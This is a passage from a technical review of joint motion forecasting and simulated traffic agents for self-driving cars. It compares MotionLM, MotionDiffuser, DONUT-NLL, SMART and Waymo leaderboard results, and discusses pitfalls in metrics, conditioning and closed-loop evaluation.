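Forecasts for individual agents became worse, however. On the standard validation set at 3 seconds, the joint version missed 19 per cent of vehicles and 21 per cent of pedestrians, compared with 11 and 7 per cent for the marginal version. Each of the six joint futures covers the whole scene, but eight agents who each choose independently between two manoeuvres have 2⁸ = 256 possible combined outcomes. This format works best when a scene contains only a few agents whose choices are closely linked.

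### Denoising all paths together

Jiang, Cornman and colleagues (2023), in *MotionDiffuser*, avoid a fixed set of futures by using diffusion. During training, they add random noise to the recorded paths of all agents and train a network *D* to restore the originals by minimising

‖*D*(*x* + *ε*; *c*, *σ*) − *x*‖²,

where *x* contains the recorded paths, *ε* is the noise, *σ* its strength and *c* the encoded scene. To make a forecast, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in 32 steps. At every step, attention lets the agents' partly restored paths influence each other.

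At the four-way stop, the network's first estimate for each car is an average of going and waiting, because the noise hides the outcome and the average minimises squared error, as it did at the fork. But the random starting noise makes one outcome slightly more likely than the other. Once A's path starts to look like going first, attention moves B's path towards waiting, and each further step makes the difference clearer. With a different noise sample, B may go first.

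The order in which the agents enter the network doesn't affect each agent's forecast, so swapping A and B just swaps their forecasts. Jiang and colleagues can also steer the result without retraining, which helps engineers create test scenarios. At each step, they shift the paths in the direction that reduces a chosen cost, such as the overlap between vehicles or the distance to a point that a car must pass through. A steered sample no longer shows what drivers are likely to do, though, so a planner shouldn't treat it as an ordinary forecast.

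The main drawback is computation time. *Mode-as-Sequence* describes repeated denoising as too slow for real-time use in a car and slower than using networks that output trajectories directly.

### MotionLM: trajectories as a language

MotionLM builds the futures of several agents from motion tokens, choosing one per agent for every half-second.

Its developers divided the possible movement along each axis, from −18 to 18 metres per step, into 128 bins of about 0.28 metres. This range covers speeds of up to 36 metres per second, enough for more than 99 per cent of the dataset. Because an agent's speed changes little in half a second, each token gives the change in movement from the previous step, measured in bins. This requires only 13 options per axis, or 13² = 169 tokens, compared with 128² = 16,384 if there were a token for every combination of bins on the two axes.

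A car travelling at 10 metres per second moves 5 metres in each half-second step. The "no change" token moves it another 5 metres. The token one bin lower moves it about 4.7 metres, and repeating that token amounts to braking at 1.1 metres per second squared. To convert a recorded path into tokens, the developers choose each token so that the reconstructed position stays as close as possible to the recorded one, which stops rounding errors from adding up.

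Let *a*ₜⁿ be the token of agent *n* at step *t*, *A*ₜ the tokens of all agents at that step, and *S* the encoded scene. MotionLM calculates the probability of a joint future as

*p*(*A*₁, …, *A*_T | *S*) = ∏ₜ ∏ₙ *p*(*a*ₜⁿ | *A*₁, …, *A*ₜ₋₁, *S*),

with *T* = 16 steps for 8 seconds. Every token depends on the earlier tokens of all agents, but not on what the others do in the same step. The developers justify this by human reaction time, since a driver needs at least half a second to release the accelerator after the car ahead brakes.

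At the four-way stop, both cars may therefore begin to roll in the same half-second. In the next step, the network accounts for both movements and will probably predict that one car slows, because one driver gives way in the recordings. The predicted paths can thus become consistent during the forecast, much as drivers adjust to each other, but the method does not guarantee that they will.

For two agents, the decoder handles a sequence of 2 × 16 = 32 tokens. A mask prevents attention to later steps. In training, the network receives the earlier recorded tokens and learns to give the next ones a high probability. When forecasting, it continues from its own tokens, so mistakes can build up. The developers suspect that the coarse vocabulary reduces this problem by hiding small errors.

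#### From rollouts to six joint modes

To make a forecast, MotionLM randomly draws a token for each of the two agents according to the predicted probabilities, adds both tokens to the sequence, and repeats this until the forecast covers 8 seconds. It draws only from the most likely tokens, which together account for 95 per cent of the probability. Each run, called a rollout, produces one joint future.

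For the leaderboard, eight separately trained copies of the network each produced 512 rollouts, or 4,096 in total. The developers then grouped them into six joint modes, using non-maximum suppression to choose the starting points and K-means to refine the groups. A rollout belongs to a group only if both agents' paths are close enough to the group's paths. Futures in which agent A goes first therefore stay separate from those in which agent B does, even if A's path is similar in both.

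A smaller number of rollouts saves time but reduces accuracy. These are the results for a single copy on the interactive validation set, with the computing time on a recent graphics processor:

| Rollouts | mAP | Miss rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.146 | 56% | 20 ms |
| 32 | 0.154 | 53% | 28 ms |
| 64 | 0.159 | 51% | 44 ms |
| 128 | 0.163 | 50% | 76 ms |
| 256 | 0.166 | 50% | 138 ms |

A car that updates its forecast ten times a second could compute at most about 128 rollouts per update, and these times are for only two agents.

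The developers also varied how often the two agents' paths could influence each other. A single copy of the network had an mAP of 0.156 when it used the other agent's motion only at the start, and 0.169 when it updated this information every half-second. Combining eight copies raised the mAP to 0.215, so ensembling contributed much more to the leaderboard score than interaction did. Interaction had a clearer effect on collisions between predicted paths, which fell from 4.0 to 2.9 per cent of scenes.

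Step-by-step forecasts don't always need such exchanges. *PV-WM* (Chi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) forecasts pedestrians' body poses together with vehicle paths in steps of 0.2 seconds. On 824 recordings from Waymo data, its error in the distance between pedestrians and vehicles was 11.9 per cent lower than that of a combination of separate models, even though information about pairs does not influence the predicted motion of either agent in the chosen version. The forecasts reach only one second ahead, which leaves people little time to react to each other.

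### Results on the interactive split

The table gives average joint scores on the interactive test set from before Waymo changed its metrics in 2024. The last column gives the share of scenes in which the two top-ranked predicted paths collide, where *MotionLM* reports it.

| Model | Method | minADE | Miss rate | mAP | Predicted collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM baseline | Pairs marginal forecasts | 1.91 m | 78% | 0.05 | 7.5% |
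| M2I | Influencer, then reactor | 1.35 m | 55% | 0.124 | – |
| Scene Transformer | Whole-scene futures | 0.98 m | 49% | 0.119 | 4.3% |
| MTR | Pairs marginal forecasts | 0.92 m | 44% | 0.204 | – |
| JFP | Scores pairs on a graph | 0.88 m | 42% | 0.205 | 2.7% |
| MotionLM | Joint rollouts | 0.89 m | 41% | 0.218 | 2.6% |

MTR treats the agents as independent, yet its mAP is almost the same as JFP's and far above that of Scene Transformer, which trains on joint futures. Good forecasts for each agent and well-ranked confidence scores matter a great deal, even when the task is to predict pairs. JFP and MotionLM are also nearly equal. MotionLM misses fewer pairs and ranks its forecasts better, while JFP's closest forecast is slightly more accurate.

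Parallel ModeSeq, which won the 2025 Interaction Prediction challenge, applies its mode sequence to pairs of agents. Each of its six joint modes has a separate vector for each agent, and attention connects the agents within a mode. To score a mode, the network takes the highest value of each feature across the mode's agents and turns the result into a single confidence score. In this version, the early-match-takes-all rule compares whole joint modes with the recording.

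*Mode-as-Sequence* lists these scores from the 2025 leaderboard:

| Entry | Soft mAP | Miss rate | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel ModeSeq | 0.298 | 37.8% | 0.77 m |
| IMPACT | 0.272 | 43.2% | 0.97 m |
| TrajFlow | 0.259 | 41.8% | 0.94 m |
| BeTop-ens | 0.257 | 43.8% | 0.98 m |
| RetroMotion | 0.256 | 43.5% | 0.93 m |
| LSTM baseline | 0.069 | 77.5% | 1.91 m |

Parallel ModeSeq was still the best entry in this list when the paper appeared in May 2026. It leads on all three scores, which is unusual because better ranking often comes with some loss of accuracy. The paper's ablations cover only forecasts for single agents, so they don't show how much the attention between agents or the joint training rule contributes.

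Its mAP can't be compared directly with MotionLM's, because Waymo updated the metrics in between. Distance errors and miss rates are probably still comparable, since the LSTM baseline's values for them are the same on the old and new leaderboards. If so, the minADE has fallen from 0.89 to 0.77 metres since MotionLM, and the miss rate from 41 to 38 per cent.

Even the winner misses more than a third of pairs. Its miss rate is 28 per cent for pairs of vehicles, 36 per cent for pairs with a pedestrian and 49 per cent for pairs with a cyclist. Its official overlap rate is 19.0 per cent overall and 29.1 per cent for pairs with a pedestrian. These overlap rates aren't comparable with MotionLM's 2.6 per cent, which covers only collisions between predicted paths.

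### "What if I merge now?"

A planner needs predictions of how other road users would respond to each candidate manoeuvre. A conditional forecast provides these by fixing the ego vehicle's path and predicting everyone else's.

Several joint forecasters can, with little change, predict what other agents will do given one agent's future. Scene Transformer predicts futures that are hidden from its input, so Ngiam and colleagues reveal one agent's path or destination. Also training the model on these tasks did not noticeably worsen its ordinary joint forecasts. In JFP, Luo and colleagues fix an agent's path by giving all its other trajectories an infinite penalty. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) proposes a model that needs only a rough path, such as a left turn inferred from a car's indicator.

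The difficulty is that recordings show which movements occur together, not which one causes the other. Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting behind another car. In 60 of 100 similar recordings, the front car drives off and the rear car follows. In the other 40, neither moves. A model trained on these recordings learns that

*P*(front car moves | rear car moves) = 60/60 = 1.

If the ego vehicle asks what happens when it drives forward, the model predicts that the front car will move out of the way. But the ego vehicle's decision doesn't make the front car move. The relevant probability is

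*P*(front car moves | do(rear car moves)) = 0.6,

where "do" means that the rear car moves regardless of what the front car does. In the other 40 per cent of cases, the ego vehicle would hit it.

MotionLM can reduce this error because it generates the future one step at a time. When the rear car's path is fixed, the front car's next token depends only on what the rear car has already done. "MotionLM: Multi-Agent Motion Forecasting as Language Modeling" compares this method with a version that sees the rear car's complete future from the start. In one scene, the rear car brakes to a stop. The step-by-step version predicts that the front car will drive on, while the version that sees the complete future wrongly predicts that it will stop too.

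Conditioning on the whole future scores better than step-by-step conditioning, even though it is the wrong kind. On the interactive validation set, MotionLM had a soft mAP of 0.395 without conditioning, 0.410 with step-by-step conditioning and 0.427 with the whole future. The extra information helps the model predict what happened in the recording, even when it leads to a dangerous answer about what the ego vehicle could cause. This leak of future information also weakens the KL test of interactivity. It may also have helped JFP, whose mAP for conditional forecasts on Waymo's internal data was 0.57, compared with 0.48 for MultiPath++, because Luo and colleagues fixed the ego vehicle's predicted path that was closest to its real one.

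A model that generates the future in time order can still mistake correlation for cause. In the earlier example of two cars waiting at a red light, if the sensors don't detect the light, MotionLM may predict that the second car will follow the first even when the first is the ego vehicle running the red light. *MotionLM* acknowledges that recordings alone cannot rule out hidden common causes like the light.

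Researchers can't determine from WOMD how good these forecasts are, because each recording shows the response to only one action. If the ego vehicle waited, nobody knows whether the driver behind would have braked had it merged.

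## How results on the leaderboard compare

Each winner of Waymo's single-agent forecasting challenge has scored higher than the one before. Over the same years, Waymo changed the ranking score and released lidar data, and most winning teams began to combine several models. A difference of 0.01 between two published scores may therefore come from one of these changes rather than from a better forecaster.

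### The winners since 2021

DenseTNT won the first challenge, which Waymo opened in March 2021 with a deadline of 31 May and $15,000 for the winning team (Waymo, 2021). The next three winners were all from the MTR family: *MTR-A* (2022), then MTR++, then *MTR v3* (Shi, Shi and Jiang, 2024), which uses lidar.

| Year | Ranked by | Winner | Score | What the team combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | mAP | DenseTNT | 0.328 | One model for each agent type |
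| 2022 | Soft mAP | MTR-A | 0.459 | Seven models |
| 2023 | Soft mAP | MTR++ | 0.474 | Several versions of MTR and MTR++ |
| 2024 | Soft mAP | MTR v3 | 0.497 | Several versions of one model, with lidar |

The 2021 challenge ranked entries by mAP, according to the DenseTNT paper. Waymo's page for the challenge now lists soft mAP instead, but Waymo introduced that score only in March 2022. Waymo's LSTM baseline had an mAP of 0.176, and Scene Transformer came fourth with 0.279. Scene Transformer's final error was much smaller than DenseTNT's (1.21 metres against 1.55) and its miss rate was almost the same, so it evidently placed lower because of how it ranked its trajectories.

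Soft mAP is more lenient than mAP, so the switch from mAP to soft mAP makes the progress from 2021 to 2022 look larger than it was. The effect is small, since soft mAP was only about 0.01 higher than mAP for the 2023 and 2024 winners.

Miss rates and distance errors can be compared more directly across the years. The baseline missed 37.5 per cent of agents, DenseTNT 15.7 per cent, MTR++ 11.2 per cent and MTR v3 11.0 per cent. Over the same four models, the final distance error fell from 2.36 metres to 1.55, 1.12 and 1.11. Most of the improvement in both measures came before 2024, although soft mAP rose by 0.023 between the last two winners.

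Parallel ModeSeq won Waymo's 2025 challenge for interacting pairs. Waymo held no formal challenge in 2026 but encourages researchers to keep submitting to the leaderboards. New single-agent entries go to the leaderboard Waymo opened in March 2024.

### Three attempts a month

The limit of three test submissions every 30 days keeps teams from fitting their models to the hidden test recordings by trial and error. Each score gives a little information about those recordings, and a team that could upload hundreds of versions would eventually find one that happened to score well on them. Uploads that fail with an error don't count toward the limit.

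Suppose a team has many equally good versions of a model, and their test scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.002. On average, the best of three would score 0.0017 above the typical version, and the best of 36, roughly a year's allowance, would score 0.0042 above it. The submission limit slows this kind of selection but doesn't prevent it, so a small lead on the leaderboard may be due to chance.

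The limit also means that teams must test most design choices on the validation set, which is why so many comparisons in research papers use validation scores.

### When two scores don't match

Validation scores tend to be slightly higher than test scores, probably because teams choose the settings that work best on the validation set. For example, *Mode-as-Sequence* reports a soft mAP of 0.456 on validation and 0.449 on test for a single ModeSeq model. That difference of 0.007 is larger than the 0.001 gap between second and third place in 2024.

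The time at which predictions are scored matters even more. The leaderboard averages scores at 3, 5 and 8 seconds, while many papers report only the 8-second result. For the joint LSTM baseline, the 8-second error for vehicle pairs was almost twice the average, so comparing one paper's 8-second error with another's average can be badly misleading.

#### Ensembles and lidar

An ensemble combines the outputs of several trained models. For MTR v3, each model supplied six trajectories per agent, and non-maximum suppression reduced the combined set to six. Ensembling usually improves the score, but running seven models takes about seven times as much computation as running one.

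In 2023, Shi's MTR++ ensemble won with a soft mAP of 0.474. A single MTR++ model scored 0.441, which was less than the runner-up's 0.448. The mAP scores for MTR v3 on the validation set show how much each change contributed:

| Model | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR++, single | 0.470 | 0.489 | 0.356 | 0.438 |
| MTR v3, single | 0.482 | 0.517 | 0.379 | 0.459 |
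| MTR v3, ensemble | 0.514 | 0.520 | 0.430 | 0.488 |

Combining models raised the average more than all the changes to the model itself. It helped cyclists most and pedestrians hardly at all.

Shi and colleagues added lidar because it shows vegetation and buildings that are missing from the map and may affect where people walk. The single model's mAP rose most for pedestrians, as they had hoped, but it rose almost as much for cyclists. The team also adapted the intention points to each scene, as in EDA, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from lidar. Waymo released no lidar data before March 2023, so earlier entries couldn't use it.

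Published tables don't always label ensembles consistently. *Mode-as-Sequence* marks MTR's entry on Argoverse 2 as an ensemble, while *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) lists the same scores among methods without ensembling. Metrics can also be mislabeled. The introduction to *MTR v3* calls the single model's 0.459 a soft mAP, but its results table lists it as mAP.

#### New buckets and new data

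In 2024, Waymo changed how it sorts recorded trajectories into buckets such as left turns and U-turns. Waymo says the effect on mAP is marginal, and it did not change the scores on older leaderboards.

EDA's published scores suggest how much the choice of buckets can change soft mAP. Knoche and colleagues list EDA's soft mAP as 0.4510, while the 2024 leaderboard in *MTR v3* lists it as 0.4596. EDA's miss rate and final error are identical in both tables, so the two scores almost certainly come from the same predictions, scored with different buckets.

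A shift of 0.009 is large compared with the progress between challenges. If MTR++ gained as much from the new buckets, the change of buckets would account for more than a third of MTR v3's lead over it. EDA's mAP of 0.449 uses the new buckets, while MTR's 0.413 uses the old ones. When both are scored with the old buckets, EDA's lead falls from 0.036 to 0.027.

Results can also depend on the dataset version. Waymo kept the leaderboards on version 1.2 when it released version 1.3.0, so the inputs in the newer training and validation files differ slightly from those in the older test set used for scoring.

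### Clustered guesses and spread guesses

The same predictions can score well on one metric and poorly on another, because distance errors favor guesses that are clustered together, while the miss rate and mAP favor guesses that are spread out.

Suppose a fast car stays in its lane with a probability of 90 per cent and moves to the next lane, 3.5 metres to the left, with a probability of 10 per cent. In either lane, it is equally likely to end anywhere along a 12-metre stretch. Waymo's hit box at 8 seconds extends 6 metres ahead and behind and 3 metres to each side. A model that may make only two guesses could use them in two ways:

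| Placement | Expected final error | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the car's own lane, 6 metres apart | 1.7 m | 90% |
| One in the middle of each lane | 3.0 m | 100% |

Placing a second guess in the same lane, rather than a different one, is better for minFDE but worse for the miss rate, because it makes the forecast more precise without adding hits.

Clustering the predictions doesn't always give the lowest distance error. If the alternative were a side street 60 metres away, ignoring it would add about 6 metres to the expected error, so the model would do better to include a prediction for it. The conflict arises mainly when the alternatives are close together or very unlikely.

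Teams have built their models around the conflict between low final error and high soft mAP. IMPACT, a forecaster from 2025, has one version that outputs six trajectories directly and another that filters a larger set. On the test set, the direct version has the smaller final error, 1.05 metres against 1.15, but the filtered version has the higher soft mAP, 0.472 against 0.443. Ensembling likewise raised ModeSeq's soft mAP from 0.449 to 0.474 but increased its final error from 1.08 to 1.18 metres.

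### Likelihood first, six trajectories later

Knoche and colleagues argued in July 2026 that researchers should stop building the benchmark's scores into training. They train a model to predict a good probability distribution, then choose the six trajectories that should score best if that distribution is right. The same model can produce one set for minFDE and another for soft mAP.

They tested this with DONUT, a forecaster that had done well on Argoverse 2 with winner-takes-all training. They called the new version DONUT-NLL, after the negative log-likelihood that it minimises. Its loss for one agent is

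*L* = −Σₜ log Σₖ *p*ₖ(*t*) *f*ₖₜ(*y*(*t*)),

where *y*(*t*) is the agent's recorded position and heading at step *t*, *f*ₖₜ is the density that mode *k* assigns to them, and *p*ₖ(*t*) is the mode's weight at that step. Unlike the single weight per mode in the usual mixture, these weights can change from step to step, so a mode that is important at 3 seconds may hardly matter at 8. This makes the distribution more flexible, but it no longer specifies which position at 3 seconds belongs with which position at 8.

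The researchers also replaced DONUT's distribution for positions. Along and across the agent's predicted heading, the new density is proportional to

exp(−|(*x* − *μ*)/*α*|ᵝ),

where *μ* is the centre, *α* the width and *β* the shape. With *β* = 2 this is a bell curve. With *β* = 1 it is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and gives more probability to large errors. The network predicts *β* along with the other values.

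#### Selecting for distance

To minimise minFDE, Knoche and colleagues draw 3,000 possible end points from the model's distribution and choose six of them at random as starting guesses. They then move the guesses to reduce

(1/3,000) Σₛ minₖ ‖*x*ₖ − *s*‖,

the average distance from each sampled end point *s* to the nearest guess *x*ₖ. An optimiser takes 300 small steps, and the whole procedure runs from ten random starts. The set with the lowest average distance becomes the forecast.

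Several other teams use k-means to reduce a large set of trajectories. K-means minimises squared distances, so it gives more weight to distant end points than minFDE does, and its centres aren't necessarily the best choice for minFDE.

#### Selecting for hits

For soft mAP, mAP and the miss rate, the selection works with Waymo's hit boxes:

1. Draw 3,000 end points, each with a position and heading.
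2. Treat every end point as if it were the true one, and place the hit box around it, turned to match its heading.
3. Choose the end point that lies inside the most boxes. The share of all 3,000 boxes that contain it becomes its confidence score.
4. Remove those boxes and repeat until there are six end points.

Suppose that, of 3,000 samples, 2,000 go straight and 1,000 turn right. The straight samples are spread along the road, and the best end point among them lies in 1,200 boxes, so it is chosen first, with a confidence of 0.40. The right turns end closer together, and one end point lies in 900 of their boxes, for a confidence of 0.30. The third end point chosen might lie in 600 of the remaining boxes for driving straight, for a confidence of 0.20. The model's estimate of the chance that these three guesses include a hit is therefore 90 per cent.

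Removing the boxes already covered spreads the guesses out, because a second guess next to the first would cover few new boxes. Choosing end points separately for each agent is only a practical approximation, because mAP ranks the predictions for all agents together.

The selection runs separately at 3, 5 and 8 seconds. The first choice at 3 seconds is then joined to the first choices at 5 and 8, the second to the second, and so on. Each joined trajectory gets the confidence of its 8-second end point. A car may not be able to drive the resulting path, since the top choice could be on the straight road at 5 seconds and on the side street at 8.

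### What the selection changes

The validation results show the effects of training and selection separately. All three models in this table use the Laplace distribution. The first number in each pair is the score of the trajectories the model outputs directly, and the second is the score after selection for that measure.

| Training | Soft mAP | minFDE |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 0.343 → 0.476 | 1.05 → 1.08 m |
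| Likelihood, one weight per trajectory | 0.340 → 0.492 | 1.09 → 1.04 m |
| Likelihood, separate weights at each step | 0.360 → 0.508 | 1.22 → 1.02 m |

Most of the improvement in soft mAP comes from the selection, which adds 0.133 to the score of the model with winner-takes-all training. Switching to likelihood with separate weights adds another 0.032, and the new position distribution then raises the score slightly, to 0.510.

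Training matters more for distance error. Selection reduced the error of the model trained with likelihood but increased that of the winner-takes-all model. The increase fits the argument by Wu and colleagues that winner-takes-all training leaves the probabilities uninformative, since the best guesses under a wrong distribution may not match real traffic.

Without selection, however, the model with the best distribution had the largest final error of the three, so a team that judged the models only by their direct outputs would have rejected it.

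### Results on the test set

The table below gives the main test results that Knoche and colleagues list. They left out models that use lidar or additional training data, so the row for MTR v3 comes from Shi and colleagues.

| Entry | Soft mAP | Miss rate | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT, six direct outputs | 0.4434 | 12.7% | 1.0497 m |
| ModeSeq | 0.4487 | 12.4% | 1.0836 m |
| EDA (old buckets) | 0.4510 | 11.7% | 1.1702 m |
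| UniMotion | 0.4642 | 11.6% | 1.1643 m |
| TrajFlow | 0.4710 | 11.6% | 1.1667 m |
| IMPACT | 0.4721 | 11.4% | 1.1540 m |
| ModeSeq, ensemble | 0.4737 | 12.0% | 1.1766 m |
| RMP-YOLO, ensemble | 0.4737 | 10.8% | 1.1188 m |
| IMPACT, ensemble | 0.4801 | 10.9% | 1.1295 m |
| MTR v3, ensemble with lidar | 0.4967 | 11.0% | 1.1062 m |
| DONUT-NLL, selected for hits | 0.5018 | 9.0% | 1.3280 m |
| DONUT-NLL, selected for distance | 0.1649 | 12.0% | 1.0304 m |

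DONUT-NLL has the best score in every column, using a single set of trained weights and no lidar. Its soft mAP is 0.022 higher than that of the IMPACT ensemble, the best earlier entry in the researchers' table, but only 0.005 higher than that of MTR v3. Both scores come from the leaderboard with the new buckets, so the change in 2024 doesn't explain the difference. The fall in the miss rate to 9.0 per cent is more convincing, because no earlier entry in the table had a rate as low as 10 per cent.

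No single set of six trajectories achieves all these results. The set selected for hits has the largest final error in the table, 22 centimetres more than MTR v3's. The set selected for distance has a very low soft mAP.

The low soft mAP of the set selected for distance must come mainly from its confidence scores. The set misses 12.0 per cent of agents, the same as the ModeSeq ensemble, which has a soft mAP of 0.474, so its trajectories include a hit about as often. Selecting for distance does not optimise the confidence scores, because minFDE ignores them.

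Knoche and colleagues object to ModeSeq's use of the hit box in training, though they use it themselves to select end points. They apply it only after training, so the model doesn't depend on it, and a researcher with a different score could keep the weights and write a new selection rule. But the leaderboard still compares DONUT-NLL, whose six end points are chosen separately for each score, with entries that submit one set for all scores.

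### A gain for MTR and a failure for QCNet

The selection also works with other teams' models. Knoche and colleagues replaced MTR's non-maximum suppression with their own selection, using samples from all 64 modes. With MTR's original training, this raised mAP on the validation set from 0.415 to 0.480 and reduced the final error from 1.24 to 1.06 metres, though again with a different selected set for each score.

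An mAP of 0.480 is close to the 0.488 of the MTR v3 ensemble, which uses lidar and a newer design. Much of the difference between models on the leaderboard may therefore come from how teams choose the final six trajectories. Changing MTR's training loss had little effect, unlike with DONUT.

For QCNet, selection improved mAP but made the distance error much worse. In a version trained on the likelihood of whole trajectories, selection raised the final error from 1.34 to 2.96 metres. Knoche and colleagues attribute this to how QCNet represents uncertainty. For each position, the model uses one width along the agent's last observed heading and one across it.

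If a car heading east will bend 45 degrees to the left but its speed is uncertain, its possible end points form a long, narrow strip pointing north-east. QCNet can widen the distribution to the east and to the north, but it can't tilt it. To cover the strip, it has to make the distribution wide in both directions, including many places where the car won't go. Selection for distance then spreads the guesses over these places too. The hit boxes cause less trouble because most of the probability remains near the centre of each mode.

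Knoche and colleagues see such failures as useful because they reveal a poor distribution that the usual scores don't show. The comparison is less informative about how well QCNet could perform on WOMD. Their versions of QCNet had an mAP of 0.196 to 0.291 on the validation set before selection, while *Mode-as-Sequence* reports 0.445 for QCNet on the same set. It also reports a final error of 1.02 metres for QCNet, only a centimetre more than DONUT-NLL's best validation result. QCNet was designed for Argoverse 2, and the two teams presumably adapted it differently.

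### Limits and newer rivals

Knoche and colleagues intend their selection rules for evaluation, and a car couldn't use them as they are. The chosen end points don't form continuous paths, and the steps between the three time marks are undefined, so the paper also doesn't report minADE, which would require a distribution over complete trajectories. Selecting for hits takes about 0.03 seconds per scene, but selecting for distance takes 0.26, which is too slow for a car that updates its forecasts ten times a second.

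The published results cover only WOMD. In early tests on Argoverse 2, the version with separate weights at each step tended to overfit, learning details of the training data that didn't carry over to new scenes. The researchers suspect that the extra flexibility of these weights was the cause. They leave joint forecasts for future work. A joint version would have to choose six combinations of end points instead of six end points for each agent.

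The original DONUT predicts a short piece of trajectory, refines it and encodes it again before predicting the next. MoCAR, a newer model published by Xu and colleagues in October 2026, skips the refinement and re-encoding. It feeds the vector for each predicted piece directly into the next prediction, which makes it faster. On the Argoverse 2 test set, MoCAR's most probable path ends 4.08 metres from the true final position on average, compared with 4.06 for DONUT. Xu and colleagues give no results for WOMD.

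As of early December 2026, DONUT-NLL's 0.5018 appears to be the highest published soft mAP for single-agent forecasts on WOMD. Teams can enter the leaderboard without publishing a paper, so it may contain higher scores.

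## What happens when forecasts drive a simulation

Waymo's forecasting leaderboards use open-loop evaluation, which compares each prediction with a recording that the model's output can't change. In closed-loop evaluation, the model's output moves a road user in a simulation, and the model must make its next prediction from the resulting situation. Its errors then become part of its input, so a model that does well in open-loop evaluation can still do badly in closed-loop evaluation.

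### How a small error grows

Suppose a model steers a car along a straight lane at 10 metres per second, in half-second steps, and always turns 1 degree too far left. In an open-loop test, the model receives the recorded position and heading before every step. Each 5-metre step therefore ends 5 × sin 1° ≈ 0.09 metres left of the true position, and the error does not grow from one step to the next.

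In closed loop, each step starts where the last one ended. The heading is off by 1 degree in the first step, 2 degrees in the second and 16 degrees in the last, so after 8 seconds the car is

5 × (sin 1° + sin 2° + … + sin 16°) = 11.8 metres

to the left of its lane centre. If the car is 2 metres wide and the lane 3.5 metres, it crosses the line within 2 seconds. A model that reads the map could steer back, but few recordings show a car that has drifted halfway out of its lane, so the model has little material from which to learn how to recover.

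*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in Wayformer, one of the strongest forecasters of its time, when it was used to move all the road users in WOMD scenes. The simulated paths were 2.5 metres from the recorded ones on average when Wayformer made a new forecast twice a second, and 6.8 metres when it made one ten times a second. More frequent updates should help an agent respond to others, but they also meant that Wayformer built on its own output 80 times in 8 seconds instead of 16. Updating less often has a drawback too, because an agent that follows its plan for half a second can't react if the car ahead brakes in the meantime.

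### The Sim Agents benchmark

Engineers test new driving software in simulation before they put it on the road. The simplest simulation replays a recording, but the other road users can't respond to what the new software does differently. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the replayed car behind follows its recorded path and hits it. Montali and colleagues point out that replayed agents make real drivers look far too aggressive, while agents that follow simple rules give way too readily.

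Waymo therefore launched the Sim Agents challenge in March 2023 and described it in *Driving Research Forward* as the first competition on simulated agents. Entrants receive 1 second of history from a WOMD scene and simulate the next 8 seconds in 80 steps. They must move every agent visible at the start of the simulation, up to 128 including the ego vehicle, and run each scene 32 times. The challenge leaves out agents that would have come into view later, which makes the task easier than real traffic, where a car may emerge from behind a truck.

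The ego vehicle and the rest of the traffic must choose their next positions separately, using only what has happened so far. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, this rule would let engineers replace the ego vehicle's software with a new release and keep the same simulated traffic. But entrants run the simulations themselves and upload only the resulting paths, so Waymo can't verify automatically that the agents reacted to each other. In 2023, Montali and colleagues checked by reading the teams' reports.

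#### How Waymo measures realism

A perfect simulator would produce each kind of behaviour as often as real traffic does. Waymo has only one recording of what happened in each scene, so it measures how probable that recording is according to the 32 simulated versions. It compares ten features:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Motion | Speed, acceleration, rate of turn, change in rate of turn |
| Interaction | Collisions, distance to the nearest object, time to collision at constant speed |
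| Map | Leaving the road, distance to the road edge, running a red light |

For each agent and feature, Waymo sorts the values from all time steps of all 32 rollouts into a histogram. Let *p*(*b*ₜ) be the share of simulated values in the bin that contains the recorded value at step *t*. The agent's score for that feature is

*m* = exp[(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*b*ₜ)],

which is the geometric mean of these shares over the *T* steps. The realism score is a weighted average over all the features, and higher is better.

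Suppose a recorded car waits for 4 seconds and then drives at a steady speed for 4 seconds. If the simulated car is stationary for 80 per cent of the time and drives at that speed for the other 20 per cent, its score for speed is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. An exact copy of the recording spends half the time on each and scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, the highest possible score here, so even an exact copy scores less than 1. Montali and colleagues submitted such copies and got 0.722. Wayformer got 0.575 when it made two forecasts a second and 0.338 when it made ten.

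Pooling the time steps also lets a simulated car set off a little earlier or later than the real one without losing points. The disadvantage is that a car that drives and then waits gets the same speed score as one that waits and then drives.

Scores from different years aren't comparable because Waymo has repeatedly changed the calculation. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023) reports a winning score of 0.5168 in that year's challenge. In December 2023, Waymo corrected its checks for collisions and leaving the road, and the same simulator, unchanged, then scored 0.645. It scored 0.730 under the 2024 rules and about 0.747 under those of 2025, when Waymo changed the weights and added a feature for red lights.

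### Simulators that predict the next token

Most of the leading simulators since 2024 choose movements from a fixed vocabulary, as MotionLM does. The best-known, *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), cuts recorded trajectories into half-second pieces and clusters them into a set of typical movements, an approach that UniMotion later adopted. As in MotionLM's rollouts, SMART draws one movement per agent at every step, but for all the agents in the scene. It reuses the vectors it computed for earlier steps, so a new step takes less than 10 milliseconds on average.

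SMART's training includes deliberate mistakes to keep errors from building up. When Wu, Gao and colleagues convert a recorded path into tokens, they sometimes replace the best-fitting token with one that is nearly as close, then choose the next token from the resulting, slightly wrong position. If the replacement puts a car 20 centimetres too far to the left, the next correct token is a movement that brings it back towards the recorded path. The network learns how to recover from small errors, which ordinary recordings rarely show.

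SMART also represents the map as tokens, each a piece of road up to 5 metres long. Using map tokens slightly lowered the scores of models trained on WOMD, probably because the standard pieces lose some detail of the road's shape. But it improved the performance on WOMD of a model trained only on nuPlan, another driving dataset, raising its interaction score from 0.593 to 0.696. The finished SMART model scored 0.721 under the 2024 rules after training only on nuPlan, and 0.759 after training on WOMD. A version with 101 million parameters instead of 7 million reached 0.761.

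#### Training on the model's own output

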